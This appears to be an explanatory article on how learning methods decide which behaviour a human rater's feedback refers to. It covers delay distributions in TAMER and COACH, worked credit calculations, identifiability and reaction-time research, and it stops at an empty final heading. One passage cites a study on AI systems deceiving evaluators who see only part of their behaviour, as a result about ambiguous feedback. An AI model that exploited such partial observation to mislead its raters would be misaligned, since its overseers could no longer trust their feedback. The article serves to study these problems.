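# Which behavior a human evaluator is reacting to when giving feedback

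## What a rating refers to and how the reference can fail

Many AI systems learn partly from people who judge their behavior. A person watches a robot drive, reads a chatbot's answer or follows a computer player through a game, and signals whether it did well. A training method then makes the approved behavior more likely and other behavior less likely. This requires both the person's verdict and information about which piece of behavior it refers to. The verdict is easy to record, but the information about what it refers to is often missing, so the method's designers have to make an assumption.

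Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where it should go left, but 10.0 seconds into its run it turns right. A person watching sees the mistake and reaches for a key that means "bad". Meanwhile, the robot's navigation software detects the error, and at 10.8 seconds the robot starts turning back towards the left-hand corridor. The person presses the key at 11.2 seconds, so the log records "bad" at a time when the robot was behaving correctly.

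The *evaluator* is the person who gives the rating, correction or label. The *target* is the behavior the evaluator was judging, in this case the wrong turn. *Credit assignment* means deciding how much of a rating each earlier action or piece of output receives. An *attribution error* occurs when a method attaches a rating to behavior other than its target, as it would by giving the whole rating to whatever the robot was doing at 11.2 seconds. The evaluator did nothing wrong, but the method blames the recovery instead of the turn. This is probably worse than random noise, because a reasonably competent agent tends to correct itself after a mistake, so blame assigned too late will tend to fall on the recovery.

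### Time steps, tokens and reward models

The robot case can be described in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent (the robot or program that acts) repeatedly observes the situation, takes an action, and observes what has changed. Each cycle is a *time step*. The observed situation is the *state*, and a state together with the action taken in it is a *state-action pair*, such as turning right at this junction. The pair matters because few actions are good or bad in every state, and turning right is fine at many other junctions.

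The shorter the time step, the harder it is for an evaluator to rate a single action. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people train agents by pressing keys for approval and disapproval. In their Tetris task, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so a person could easily rate a single placement. In their other task, a simulated car on a hillside took a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate just one with a key press. If the delivery robot acts five times a second, six time steps pass between the wrong turn and the press.

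A language model produces text in *tokens*, often words or parts of words. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so an answer of a few hundred words is a run of several hundred actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "segment" for a continuous sequence of steps within a longer run. In text, the stretch that an evaluator marks is a *span*. The survey also describes a trade-off between large and small units. Feedback on a long stretch gives the human more context and covers more behavior, but it leaves a credit assignment problem. Feedback on single steps is much easier to learn from but often too tedious to give.

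Ratings take human time, so in many systems engineers train a *reward model* to predict them and then train the agent on the predictions. The reward model can spread an attribution error. If it has learned from the log that swinging back at a junction is bad, it will give low scores to similar recoveries that no person watched.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem down formally. The interface yields a measurement *m*, such as a key press or a slider position. A translation function φ turns the measurement into a target *T* and a feedback value *r*:

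φ: *m* → (*T*, *r*)

In the robot case, *m* is "bad at 11.2 seconds", *r* might be −1, and *T* is the part in doubt. For buttons and sliders, they note, most work in machine learning assumes that φ returns the measurement unchanged. An earlier formalism, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), has a comparable "grounding function" that maps whatever a person chose to a course of behavior, or to a probability distribution over several. The distribution can represent uncertainty about what the person meant, although the paper often simplifies it to a single course of behavior.

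### Latency, misbinding and attention shifts

*Latency* is the time between the target and the evaluator's recorded response. Part of it is the time needed to see, decide and move a finger. Part of it may be choice, since an evaluator can wait to see whether the robot corrects itself. Either way, the evaluator has the right event in mind, and *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) accordingly describes a delay from "the event to which they meant to give feedback". If someone stopped the run and asked what was bad, the evaluator would answer "the right turn". Because only the timing of the response is misleading, a method can correct for latency by looking back over a stretch of recent time (the *credit window*), provided it has a decent estimate of the *delay distribution*, the probability of each possible latency.

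*Misbinding* means perceiving a feature or event as belonging to an earlier or later moment than it did. Suppose the robot scraped the wall during the wrong turn, but the evaluator heard the scrape as part of the swing back. The evaluator is right to object to the scrape but, if asked which behavior was at fault, will sincerely point to the recovery. Psychologists produce the effect with rapid streams of characters. *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain* (Zivony and Eimer, 2024) describes how people looking for a red digit among grey ones often report a neighboring item as the red one. Subtracting a reaction time does not correct this error, because the evaluator has the order of events wrong. Those streams run much faster than most behavior that people rate, so misbinding may matter less for a slow robot than for fast speech or video.

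An *attention shift* occurs when the evaluator's attention moves and they miss an event or notice it late. For example, an evaluator might glance at a phone as the robot turns. They look up two seconds later and either see the robot in the wrong corridor and press "bad", or see it back on course and press nothing. Evaluators can also miss an event while looking at the screen, because people focused on one thing can miss another in plain view.

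When an evaluator misses an event, the log contains no feedback on it, and methods treat missing feedback differently. Knox and Stone's algorithm learns nothing from a time step without a rating, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have quit. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes an earlier method for robots under human supervision that rewards states in which the human did not step in. That method treats a state as approved even if the human missed it while looking at a phone.

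The three sources overlap. A late shift of attention lengthens latency and may also cause misbinding. Zivony and Eimer link such errors to delays in deploying attention, which favor whatever comes after what the person was looking for. The sources are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. A better estimate of reaction time helps little if the evaluator has the order of events wrong, and not at all if the evaluator saw nothing.

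### Wrong judgments and delayed consequences

Now suppose the evaluator has misread the floor plan and believes that right is the correct way. Another robot turns left, and the evaluator promptly presses "bad". If the method assigns the rating to the left turn, it has identified the action the evaluator meant, but the rating itself is wrong. Better timing can't correct the evaluator's mistake. The log looks much the same as when a rating is assigned to the wrong action, since both show a "bad" beside a good action. Such an entry alone therefore doesn't show that the evaluator didn't know the task.

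A glance away can lead to either fault. An evaluator who misses the wrong turn altogether and looks up to see the robot swerve across the corridor may judge the swerve itself reckless. The low rating then refers to the swerve, even if the rating is unfair.

Reinforcement learning also has an older credit assignment problem, which arises with no human in the loop. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and describes it as learning to associate actions with distant outcomes. In the survey's simplest illustration, an agent makes a series of choices and earns a reward only if it reaches a certain square. The first choice alone determines whether it gets there, so an agent that receives the reward must find out that its later choices made no difference.

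That is a question about causes, whereas attribution concerns which behavior a person had in mind. No one meant anything by the reward for reaching the square, so we can only ask what caused it. A person who presses a key to give feedback usually does mean a particular behavior, and a method can misidentify that behavior even when it gets the causes right.

Knox and Stone argue that an attentive human trainer removes the older problem of tracing a result back to the decision that caused it. They reason that the trainer has already weighed the turn's long-term effects and rates it shortly afterwards, so the method has only a small window to search. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, more cautiously describe a lesser credit assignment problem and point out that many state-action pairs can still fall between the behavior and the rating.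 The cautious version seems right, also because people sometimes rate a result and not the decision behind it. If the evaluator presses "bad" when the robot bumps into the end of the wrong corridor, and means the bump, then crediting the bump is correct, but the method still has to find the turn that led there.

### What each form of feedback puts on record

Along with the rating, some feedback interfaces save a timestamp, some save a marked place in the output, and some save neither. This difference largely determines which sources of attribution error can do harm.

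| Form of feedback | What the system records | Latency | Misbinding | Attention shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live button press | Verdict and clock time | Yes | Yes | Yes: a missed event leaves no entry |
| Continuous rating | A value for every moment | Yes | Yes | Yes: the old value stays in force |
| Takeover | Clock time, then the person's own actions | Yes, including deliberate waiting | Yes | Yes: the person steps in late or never |
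| Step or span label | A marked place | No | Unlikely in still text, possible in audio and video | Yes: the reader skims past a fault |
| One rating for a whole output | Verdict only | No | Little effect, since the record has no order of events | Yes: part of the output may decide the verdict |

When an evaluator gives feedback by pressing a button live, the learning algorithm has to infer from the timing which behavior the press refers to. Knox and Stone assume that each press concerns exactly one state-action pair, and concede that this "will undoubtedly be wrong at times". A person may well press once for a whole clumsy maneuver. Knox and Stone expect such errors to matter little, because their method spreads the credit over several recent time steps.

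For a continuous rating, the evaluator moves a slider or dial while the behavior runs. Every time step gets its own value, but that value may not be a verdict on that step, because the hand lags as it does with a key. A sudden change of opinion may also appear in the record as a gradual slope. Inattention is harder to spot than with a button, because a slider that nobody is touching still produces numbers. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a variant called reward sketching, in which the evaluator draws a curve with the mouse while watching a recording. If the interface allows pausing and rewinding, the evaluator can place a dip in the curve at the behavior that prompted it, which makes the curve closer to a set of marks than to a live reaction.

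A *takeover* is the moment a person seizes control from a robot or other agent. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path and whose supervisor steps in just before it hits a tree. The supervisor may have been distracted, may have been waiting for the robot to recover, or may have been unable to see the small errors until they added up. In each case, the time of the takeover shows when the faulty behavior ended but not when it began. Some of the actions shortly before a takeover may have been harmless, and if the supervisor was reacting to accumulated drift, the feedback may not refer to any single action.

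When a person takes over, their own driving provides an example of what to do instead. An emergency stop, which Kaufmann and colleagues treat as a close relative of a takeover, provides no such example. They also distinguish intervening during the run from correcting it afterwards. A later correction leaves the agent's full original behavior available for comparison, whereas after a takeover one can only estimate what the agent would have done next.

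People make step and span labels by reading or replaying finished output and marking a place in it. A *process label* judges one step of a solution rather than its final answer. Latency doesn't matter here, because a mark on line six means line six whether the reader took two seconds or ten minutes. But it can still be unclear what the reader is reacting to. If a wrong sign in line three leads to a negative length in line six, and the reader marks line six, the label is in the right place if they object to the impossible length, but three lines late if they meant to mark the sign error. A mark can also be too broad, as when a reader marks a whole sentence because of one wrong date and so faults a dozen or more tokens that had nothing to do with the error.

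A single rating for a whole output, such as a thumbs-down on an answer or a choice between two video clips, isn't attached to any particular part of the output, though the evaluator may have had one in mind. Metz and colleagues call it "partial coverage" when an evaluator rates an entire episode but is really responding to one salient part. The training method then has to distribute the rating across the output, and a simple way is to spread it evenly. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes a set-up for conversational agents in which every token receives the same credit from one final score, so errors and their later repair count alike. That score comes from an automatic check of the end result, but a person's thumbs-down would spread in the same way. If the delivery robot gets a single "bad" for its whole run, this rule assigns equal blame to the wrong turn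 and the recovery.

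## How learning systems link a rating to behavior

When a rating has a timestamp, a training method can work backward from that time to estimate which behavior the evaluator was rating, instead of spreading the rating evenly over the whole run. The best-known rule for doing this comes from TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the framework that Knox and Stone built for their Tetris and Mountain Car experiments. Several later systems keep the rule but change the delay distribution or use the resulting credit differently.

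### TAMER's credit rule

A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(*s*, *a*), which predicts the rating the trainer would give for action *a* in state *s*. It then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In Tetris, the agent can assign each rating to the placement just before it. In the faster car task, Knox and Stone needed a way to divide a rating among recent steps.

Under their assumption of one target per press, each step's credit is a probability. Let *f*(*x*) be the delay distribution, written as a probability density over the number of seconds *x* between the target and the press. Number the steps backwards from the press, so that step 1 is the most recent, and let *t*ᵢ be the time since step *i* began, with *t*₀ = 0. The credit for step *i* is then

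*c*ᵢ = P(the target lies in step *i*) = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *t*ᵢ₋₁ to *t*ᵢ

A step's credit is the area under the density curve *f* over the time that the step occupied. The credits of all the steps add up to 1. Only one step is assumed to be the target, but several receive credit because it is uncertain which one it was. Knox and Stone always set *f* to zero below 0.2 seconds because they believed that nobody responds faster than that, a view supported by Hockley's reaction-time data.

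The program runs through the following cycle once per time step:

1. It reads the clock and collects any ratings since the last cycle as a single number *h*. If *h* is zero, it skips to step 5.
2. For each time step still in the credit window, it calculates the credit and multiplies it by that step's features, a list of numbers describing the state and action. It adds the results into one blended list.
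3. It predicts a rating for the blend, using a linear model with weights *w*, and subtracts the prediction from *h* to get the error.
4. It changes *w* by the error times the blend times a small step size.
5. It observes the new state, takes the action with the highest predicted rating, adds that action's features to the window and drops steps too old to be a plausible target.

Because the model is linear, its prediction for the blend equals the credit-weighted average of its predictions for the individual steps. A step with three times the credit of another therefore has three times the influence on the update.

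Knox and Stone's claim that an attentive trainer removes reinforcement learning's usual credit problem explains the last step of the cycle. Their agent, TAMER, compares predicted ratings for its next action and never adds up future rewards, so learning becomes ordinary supervised learning from labeled examples. This works if the trainer has already counted an action's consequences in the rating. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues simulated a trainer who rated each move in a 10-by-10 grid only by its immediate reward. TAMER did badly, while Q-learning, a standard method that does add up future rewards, did well. Shah and colleagues also cite behavioral evidence that people don't typically rate in this short-sighted way, so it may be fairly safe to assume that trainers count consequences when they can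 see what an action will lead to. Knox and Stone leave open the cases where the behavior is partly hidden or its results come late.

### A worked example

Take the simulated car, which acts every 150 milliseconds, and suppose the trainer presses "bad" exactly as a step ends. (Read literally, Knox and Stone's pseudocode treats every press this way, because the program checks the keys only once per cycle and measures credit from that moment. This can add up to 150 milliseconds to the apparent latency.)

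For the car, Knox and Stone used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which makes every latency in that range equally likely. The range is 0.4 seconds wide, so the density is 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second. The most recent step began 0.15 seconds before the press, so it gets no credit. The second most recent covers 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before the press. Of that step, 0.10 seconds falls in the range, so its credit is 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25. The third and fourth fall wholly inside the range and get 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 each.

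Knox and Stone also plot a gamma distribution with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28, a lopsided curve with a long tail. Shifted by 0.2 seconds to match their minimum latency, it peaks at 0.48 seconds and has a mean of 0.76 seconds. The probability of a latency longer than *x* seconds is then (1 + *u*)e⁻ᵘ, where *u* = (*x* − 0.2)/0.28. A step's credit is the difference between this probability at the step's two ends.

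| Step, counting back from the press | Seconds before the press | Uniform (0.2 to 0.6 s) | Shifted gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00–0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.30–0.45 | 0.375 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.375 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 0.60–0.75 | 0 | 0.166 |
| 6 | 0.75–0.90 | 0 | 0.128 |
| 7 | 0.90–1.05 | 0 | 0.093 |
| 8 and older | More than 1.05 | 0 | 0.194 |

If the trainer took 1.0 second to respond, the target lies in step 7. The uniform distribution assigns none of the blame to the target and all of it to what the car did between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds later. Further presses with the same latency would reinforce the mistake. The gamma distribution assigns about 9 percent of the blame to the target, but it assigns more to each of steps 3 to 6, and no single step gets more than about 19 percent.

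The gamma distribution's long tail is a disadvantage when the trainer responds quickly. With a latency of 0.5 seconds, the target is step 4, which receives a credit of 0.375 under the uniform distribution and only about half as much under the gamma.

The delivery robot's evaluator pressed "bad" at 11.2 seconds, 1.2 seconds after the wrong turn. The 0.2-to-0.6-second window therefore assigns credit to what the robot did between 10.6 and 11.0 seconds. The robot started turning back at 10.8 seconds, so half the credit goes to the recovery and half to the movement before it. The shifted gamma would reduce the recovery's share to about 16 percent, but it would give only about 9 percent to the first fifth of a second of the wrong turn.

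A designer can also make the window very wide. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which replaces the linear model with a neural network, used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 4 seconds. A target 1.0 second back falls well within that window, but with 150-millisecond steps it would get about 4 percent of the credit, the same as each of some two dozen other steps. Poole and Lee describe the best choice of density as unclear and largely unexplored.

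### Weighting the prediction, the rating or the loss

A method can use the credits in several ways. The original version of TAMER weights its prediction Ĥᵢ for each recent step by that step's credit *c*ᵢ and compares the sum with the rating *h*, so the error is *h* − Σ *c*ᵢĤᵢ.

A later version, which *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* calls "delay-weighted aggregate reward", labels each step with its credit times the rating. If several ratings could refer to the same step, its label is the sum of these products. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes labels of this kind for an agent playing a Mario game, and *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) likewise multiplies the trainer's rating by a weight from a gamma curve.

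Warnell and colleagues instead weight the loss, the quantity that training reduces. They label every step in the window with the full rating and multiply each step's squared error by its credit: Σ *c*ᵢ(*h* − Ĥᵢ)².

These choices can lead to quite different predictions from the same press. Suppose the car repeats one sequence of three different state-action pairs, and the trainer presses "bad" (−1) after each repetition. The uniform window gives the three pairs credits of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. If the model stores a separate prediction for each pair and starts from zero, training settles on these values:

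| Step | Credit | Weighting the prediction | Weighting the rating | Weighting the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.73 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.375 | −1.09 | −0.375 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.375 | −1.09 | −0.375 | −1 |

When the credits weight the loss, the system ends up predicting that all three steps are equally bad. The credits affect only how fast each prediction reaches that value, until other ratings make the predictions differ. When the credits weight the rating instead, a single "bad" leads the system to predict that each step is mildly bad.

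The first method only requires its predictions to add up to the right total, which gives it an advantage if the same actions also appear in other sequences. Each new sequence adds an equation, and together the equations can show which action accounts for the low ratings. In principle, the method can then recover the trainer's view of each action, provided the delay distribution is right. The other two methods keep attributing part of the low rating for a mistake to the actions near it, so an action that usually comes just after a mistake will continue to look worse than it is.

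Adding up ratings can also make a later reward weaken the behavior it was meant to reinforce. In a test in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a trainer used a rapid burst of rewards to teach a robot to stay still near a ball, and TAMER combined the rewards into one large value. Later the trainer rewarded the robot once for staying still when both the ball and another object were in view. This single reward was smaller than the value already learned, so it lowered the prediction for staying still, and the robot drove off.

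### A fixed shift and COACH's eligibility trace

The simplest alternative to a delay distribution is to assume that everyone responds after the same delay, such as 0.2 seconds, and assign the whole rating to the step that occurred that long before it. The rating goes to the correct step if the evaluator's actual delay matches the assumed one, but all of it goes to the wrong step if the two differ by more than a step.

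COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduces, softens the fixed shift with an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions. It doesn't predict ratings. Each rating directly makes the recorded actions more or less likely. At every time step *t* the program updates the trace *e* and then the policy's parameters θ:

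*e* ← λ*e* + ∇π(*s*ₜ₋d, *a*ₜ₋d) / π(*s*ₜ₋d, *a*ₜ₋d)

θ ← θ + α*he*

π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and the fraction is the change in θ that would make the action from *d* steps ago more likely. The learning rate α scales the update, and *h* is again the rating. The decay rate λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly an action's weight in the update shrinks as the action gets older.

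On a small wheeled robot that acted every 33 milliseconds, the designers set *d* to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds. They put typical human delays at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so the shift accounts for only the fastest responses and the trace has to account for the rest. For ordinary ratings of +1 and −1 they used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's weight about every 0.45 seconds. An action taken 1.0 second before the press still gets about 29 percent of the largest weight.

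A special +4 reward used λ = 0.9999. Each behavior took less than two minutes to train, and an action two minutes old would still have about 70 percent of full weight. Pressing +4 therefore rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session, which suits a trainer who wants to reward a long maneuver.

It's safer to make the shift too short than too long. If it is too short, the target has faded somewhat but is still in the trace when the rating arrives. If it is too long, the target has not yet entered the trace, so the rating affects only earlier actions.

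With a trace, every rating also changes the probability of many actions that the trainer wasn't judging, but Shah and colleagues show that these attribution errors can cancel out. Their proof concerns a variant of COACH in which the trace doesn't fade and ratings measure an action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than the agent's usual behavior in that state. (The human experiment that motivated COACH suggested that people rate somewhat like this.) Reordering the sum of all updates shows that each action receives its own rating plus every later one. But an agent's advantages average to zero over the actions it might take in any state, so the later ratings contribute nothing on average.

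By the same algebra, a delayed rating does little harm if the trace doesn't fade, because the rating meant for an action is still among the later ratings credited to it. The cancellation holds only over many ratings, though, and any single update still changes the probability of actions the rating wasn't about. It also depends on how the trainer rates. If a trainer rates the delivery robot's wrong turn "bad" for all the trouble it will cause, and then presses "bad" again at each step along the wrong corridor, the later ratings no longer average zero and the turn is penalized twice for the same consequences. Shah and colleagues also conclude that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy when ratings reflect immediate reward or simply whether the action matches the one the trainer intended, because the algorithm doesn't discount distant rewards.

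### Why ratings alone may not reveal the delay

Each of these methods needs a delay distribution, a shift or a decay rate. Sometimes a system can't learn this from the ratings themselves, however many it has.

Suppose an agent alternates between two actions, A and B, and the trainer gives a "bad" rating during every B. The trainer may be reacting to B within the same step, or to A one step late. Both explanations predict the same record, so more ratings from this pattern can't show which is correct.

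If the delay can vary, there are still more explanations. Let *q* be the probability that a rating arrives an odd number of steps after its target, and let *r*(A) and *r*(B) be the trainer's opinions of the two actions. If the trainer rates every action, counting silence as zero, the average ratings during each action are:

during B: (1 − *q*) *r*(B) + *q* *r*(A) = −1

during A: (1 − *q*) *r*(A) + *q* *r*(B) = 0

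If *q* = 0, A is worth 0 and B is worth −1. If *q* = 1, A is worth −1 and B is worth 0. If *q* = 0.2, A is worth about +0.33 and B about −1.33. All three solutions fit the record equally well because it contains only two numbers, and there are three unknowns (*q* and the values of A and B).

*Identifiability* is whether data of a given kind could ever determine the answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies it for evaluators who see only part of what an agent does. The paper shows that different reward functions can sometimes produce the same feedback, and it constructs a case so ambiguous that a learning system could rank the worst action as the best. The learning system in that analysis starts with an accurate model of how the evaluator's observations and beliefs relate to the agent's behavior. In the A/B case, the corresponding fact is the delay, which is unknown. Even if the delay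 were known, the ratings might not determine the values of A and B. If *q* is exactly one half, raising A's value and lowering B's by the same amount leaves the average ratings unchanged.

Varying the agent's behavior separates the explanations. If the agent does A twice and then B twice, an evaluator who dislikes B and responds at once will press during both Bs, while one who dislikes A and responds a step late will press during the second A and the first B. Putting a third action C after A also works if C is known to be harmless, because a press during C would then point to A. Slowing the agent down can help too, because human latency is measured in seconds. If each step lasts three seconds, a "bad" that used to arrive during B will arrive during A if A was the target.

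A competent agent may behave too consistently to produce this variation. If the delivery robot corrects every wrong turn after 0.8 seconds, an engineer can't tell from the log whether people dislike the wrong turn or the correction. To find out, the engineer could let some wrong turns run longer, or have the robot make the same correcting swing when it had not gone wrong. TAMER also needs a way to use the results, since its designers fix the delay distribution in advance. New behavior will change its predictions of ratings but won't correct a wrong assumption about latency.

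The delay may also depend on the rating, if evaluators praise at once but wait before blaming. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (2026) includes an artificial test of such delays, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among four image classifiers and receives reports, some of them late, on whether its choices were right. Each report identifies the classifier but not the round. In one condition, successes are reported at once and errors 128 rounds late. In the other, the same share of each classifier's reports is late, but which ones are late is random. Each classifier's delay distribution is therefore the same in both conditions, but lateness indicates an error only in the first. A method that uses one delay density for all ratings, such as TAMER, can't represent a delay that depends on the rating. If blame is slower than praise, a density that fits the average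 delay will tend to assign blame to behavior that came after what the evaluator was reacting to.

### Simulations with a wrong delay distribution

A simulation can test these assumptions directly because the programmer knows which behavior each rating refers to. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in two small grid worlds, a maze and a taxi task in which the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. A simulated evaluator gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer to its current goal and −1 otherwise. Ratings arrived after zero, one or two steps, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The methods that allowed for delay gave each of these delays a probability of one third. Results were averages over 30 runs, with extreme values trimmed.

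One study compared four methods. A deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, learned only from the task's rewards. A second agent added each human rating to the reward for the step in which it arrived, ignoring the evaluator's delay. Deep TAMER learned only from ratings. The new method, DQN-TAMER, learned to predict task rewards and human ratings separately and combined the predictions when choosing an action, giving the ratings less influence over time.

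Under these delay probabilities, the agent that ignored delay attached 70 percent of its ratings to a step after the target. It had learned better than the plain DQN in the maze without delay, but with delay the two performed about equally. This comparison shows feedback becoming useless rather than harmful, although Arakawa and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that ignoring delay can have totally "negative" effects. DQN-TAMER did best overall, even though it assumed the wrong delay distribution.

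This is encouraging but weak evidence that the shape of the distribution hardly matters. DQN-TAMER differs from the delay-ignoring agent in several ways besides its treatment of delay, and the experiments include no version with the correct probabilities, so they don't measure how much the wrong ones hurt performance. The assumed distribution was also only mildly wrong. It covered all three possible delays, so the target was always inside the credit window. The simulations therefore don't test the failure in the car example, where the evaluator takes 1.0 second to respond and the window closes at 0.6 seconds.

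## Reaction-time experiments

In the car example, a latency of 1.0 second put the target outside a credit window that closed at 0.6 seconds. Psychologists have timed such responses since the mid-19th century, when Franciscus Donders compared three tasks: responding to any signal, responding to some signals and ignoring others, and choosing among several responses. Donders assumed that perceiving, deciding and moving happen one after another without overlap. If so, subtracting the average time for a simpler task from that for a harder one gives the duration of the added mental step.

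Most of a reaction time is spent deciding. *Reaction Times*, a Radboud University course text, shows this for eye movements. A signal from the eye reaches a relay in the midbrain about 40 milliseconds after a light appears, and electrical stimulation of that relay moves the eyes after about 20 more. The shortest route therefore takes about 60 milliseconds, yet people take about 260 on average to look at a bright target. Even when targets were identical and predictable, one participant's eye movements began anywhere from 146 to 270 milliseconds after the target appeared. An evaluator has more to decide than where a light is, so the decision probably also accounts for much of the length and variability of rating times.

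### Hockley's search tasks

Knox and Stone cite William Hockley's *Analysis of response time distributions in the study of cognitive processes* (1984) to support their assumptions about delay. In Hockley's visual-search task, people looked for a target among several items on a screen. In his memory-search task, they held several items in mind and decided whether a single item on the screen was one of them. In both tasks, people responded more slowly on average when they had more items to search (a larger *set size*). The figure that Knox and Stone reprint shows one subject's correct "no" responses.

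Reaction-time distributions are lopsided, with a steep rise at the fastest responses (the *leading edge*) and a long tail of slow ones. A larger set of items moved the leading edge later in visual search, but in memory search it lengthened the tail and hardly moved the leading edge.

Hockley described these changes with the *ex-Gaussian* distribution, which treats each response time as the sum of two random times. One comes from a normal distribution with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma), and the other from an exponential distribution with mean τ (tau). Roughly, μ and σ describe the distribution's leading edge and τ its tail. The mean response time is μ + τ and the variance is σ² + τ². Larger sets mostly raised μ in visual search and τ in memory search.

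The difference matters for credit assignment. Matzke (2014), in *Bayesian explorations in mathematical psychology*, plots an ex-Gaussian with μ = 0.5, σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.3 seconds, which has a mean of 0.8 seconds. Raising either μ or τ by half a second raises the mean to 1.3 seconds, but the resulting latencies look quite different:

| | μ = 1.0, τ = 0.3 | μ = 0.5, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean latency | 1.3 s | 1.3 s |
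| Standard deviation | 0.30 s | 0.80 s |
| Responses within 0.9 s | 0.1% | 39% |
| Responses after 2.5 s | 0.7% | 8% |

A designer can correct for a larger μ by shifting the credit window further back, but a larger τ requires widening the window, because some responses still come early while others come very late.

A much larger experiment only partly confirmed Hockley's pattern. In *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?*, Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues (2011) gave 28 people three kinds of visual search, with 3 to 18 items on the screen and about 500 trials per person in each condition. Set size made no clear difference when people looked for a red bar among green ones. When they looked for a 2 among 5s, larger sets spread the distribution out. If the 2 was present, the fastest responses still started at about the same point. If it was absent, the whole distribution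 also moved later. Hockley had found little change in τ during visual search, but here τ changed with set size in the two harder searches. So it is not a general rule that searching a scene moves the leading edge while searching memory stretches the tail.

The same data broadly support the shape of TAMER's gamma distribution. Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues found that gamma curves fitted slightly less well than the ex-Gaussian, with shape values of about 2 to 3 in most conditions, in line with TAMER's 2.0. Difficulty mainly affected the scale, which TAMER keeps fixed. The experiment also supports TAMER's minimum latency of 0.2 seconds, since the researchers discarded only 80 of nearly 112,000 responses for being faster than that or extremely slow.

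### Why harder judgments take longer

In an *evidence-accumulation model*, a person gathers noisy evidence over time and responds when the running total reaches a bound. When the evidence is weaker, the total takes longer to reach a bound, and noise is more likely to produce the wrong response. The *diffusion model* is the best-known version for choices between two responses.

Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, derive simple formulas for both effects. Let *x* be the strength of the signal, *k* the person's sensitivity to it, *A* the height of the bound relative to the noise, and *t*ᵣ the time spent on everything except deciding. Then

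mean latency = (*A* / *kx*) tanh(*Akx*) + *t*ᵣ

probability of a correct response = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*Akx*))

The latency falls towards *t*ᵣ as the signal gets stronger and rises towards *A*² + *t*ᵣ as the signal vanishes. The formulas fit data from two monkeys that watched a field of dots, some drifting together to the left or right, and reported the direction by looking to one side. People doing a similar task without being told to hurry usually take about a second when the motion is weakest.

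Because both formulas depend on *Akx*, accuracy can stand in for difficulty. With *A*² = 0.5 seconds and *t*ᵣ = 0.3 seconds, values within the range that Palmer, Huk and Shadlen use to illustrate the model, the averages are:

| Share of correct judgments | Decision time | Total latency |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.21 s | 0.51 s |
| 90% | 0.36 s | 0.66 s |
| 75% | 0.46 s | 0.76 s |
| 50% (guessing) | 0.50 s | 0.80 s |

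Suppose an engineer measures an evaluator's average latency on obvious faults as 0.51 seconds and subtracts that delay from the time of all feedback. For a subtler fault, which the evaluator recognizes only 75 percent of the time, the estimated time is on average about a quarter of a second too late. At five time steps a second, the feedback is assigned to roughly the next step. A fixed delay therefore misplaces feedback on subtle faults more than on obvious ones, and consistently assigns it to later behavior. TAMER's window of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds includes the average latency for the obvious fault but not for the subtle one.

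Caution widens the gap in decision time between obvious and subtle faults. If the evaluator requires twice as much evidence, decision time rises from 0.21 to 0.44 seconds for the obvious fault and from 0.46 to 1.46 seconds for the subtle one. Accuracy on the subtle fault improves from 75 to 90 percent. Telling evaluators to rate carefully could therefore make their verdicts more accurate but make it harder for a system to identify which behavior each verdict refers to.

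Some psychologists have used the ex-Gaussian to separate the parts of latency, reading τ as decision time and μ as the time for perceiving and moving. Others have assigned the parts the other way round. Matzke and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers tested the idea by simulating responses with the diffusion model and fitting ex-Gaussians to them. Weaker evidence mainly raised τ, and extra time for perceiving and moving raised only μ. But a higher bound, which represents more careful responding, raised both, and a bias towards one response lowered μ. An engineer who sees μ rise in a log therefore can't tell whether the evaluator is moving more slowly or being more careful.

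### Choices, closely spaced events and anticipation

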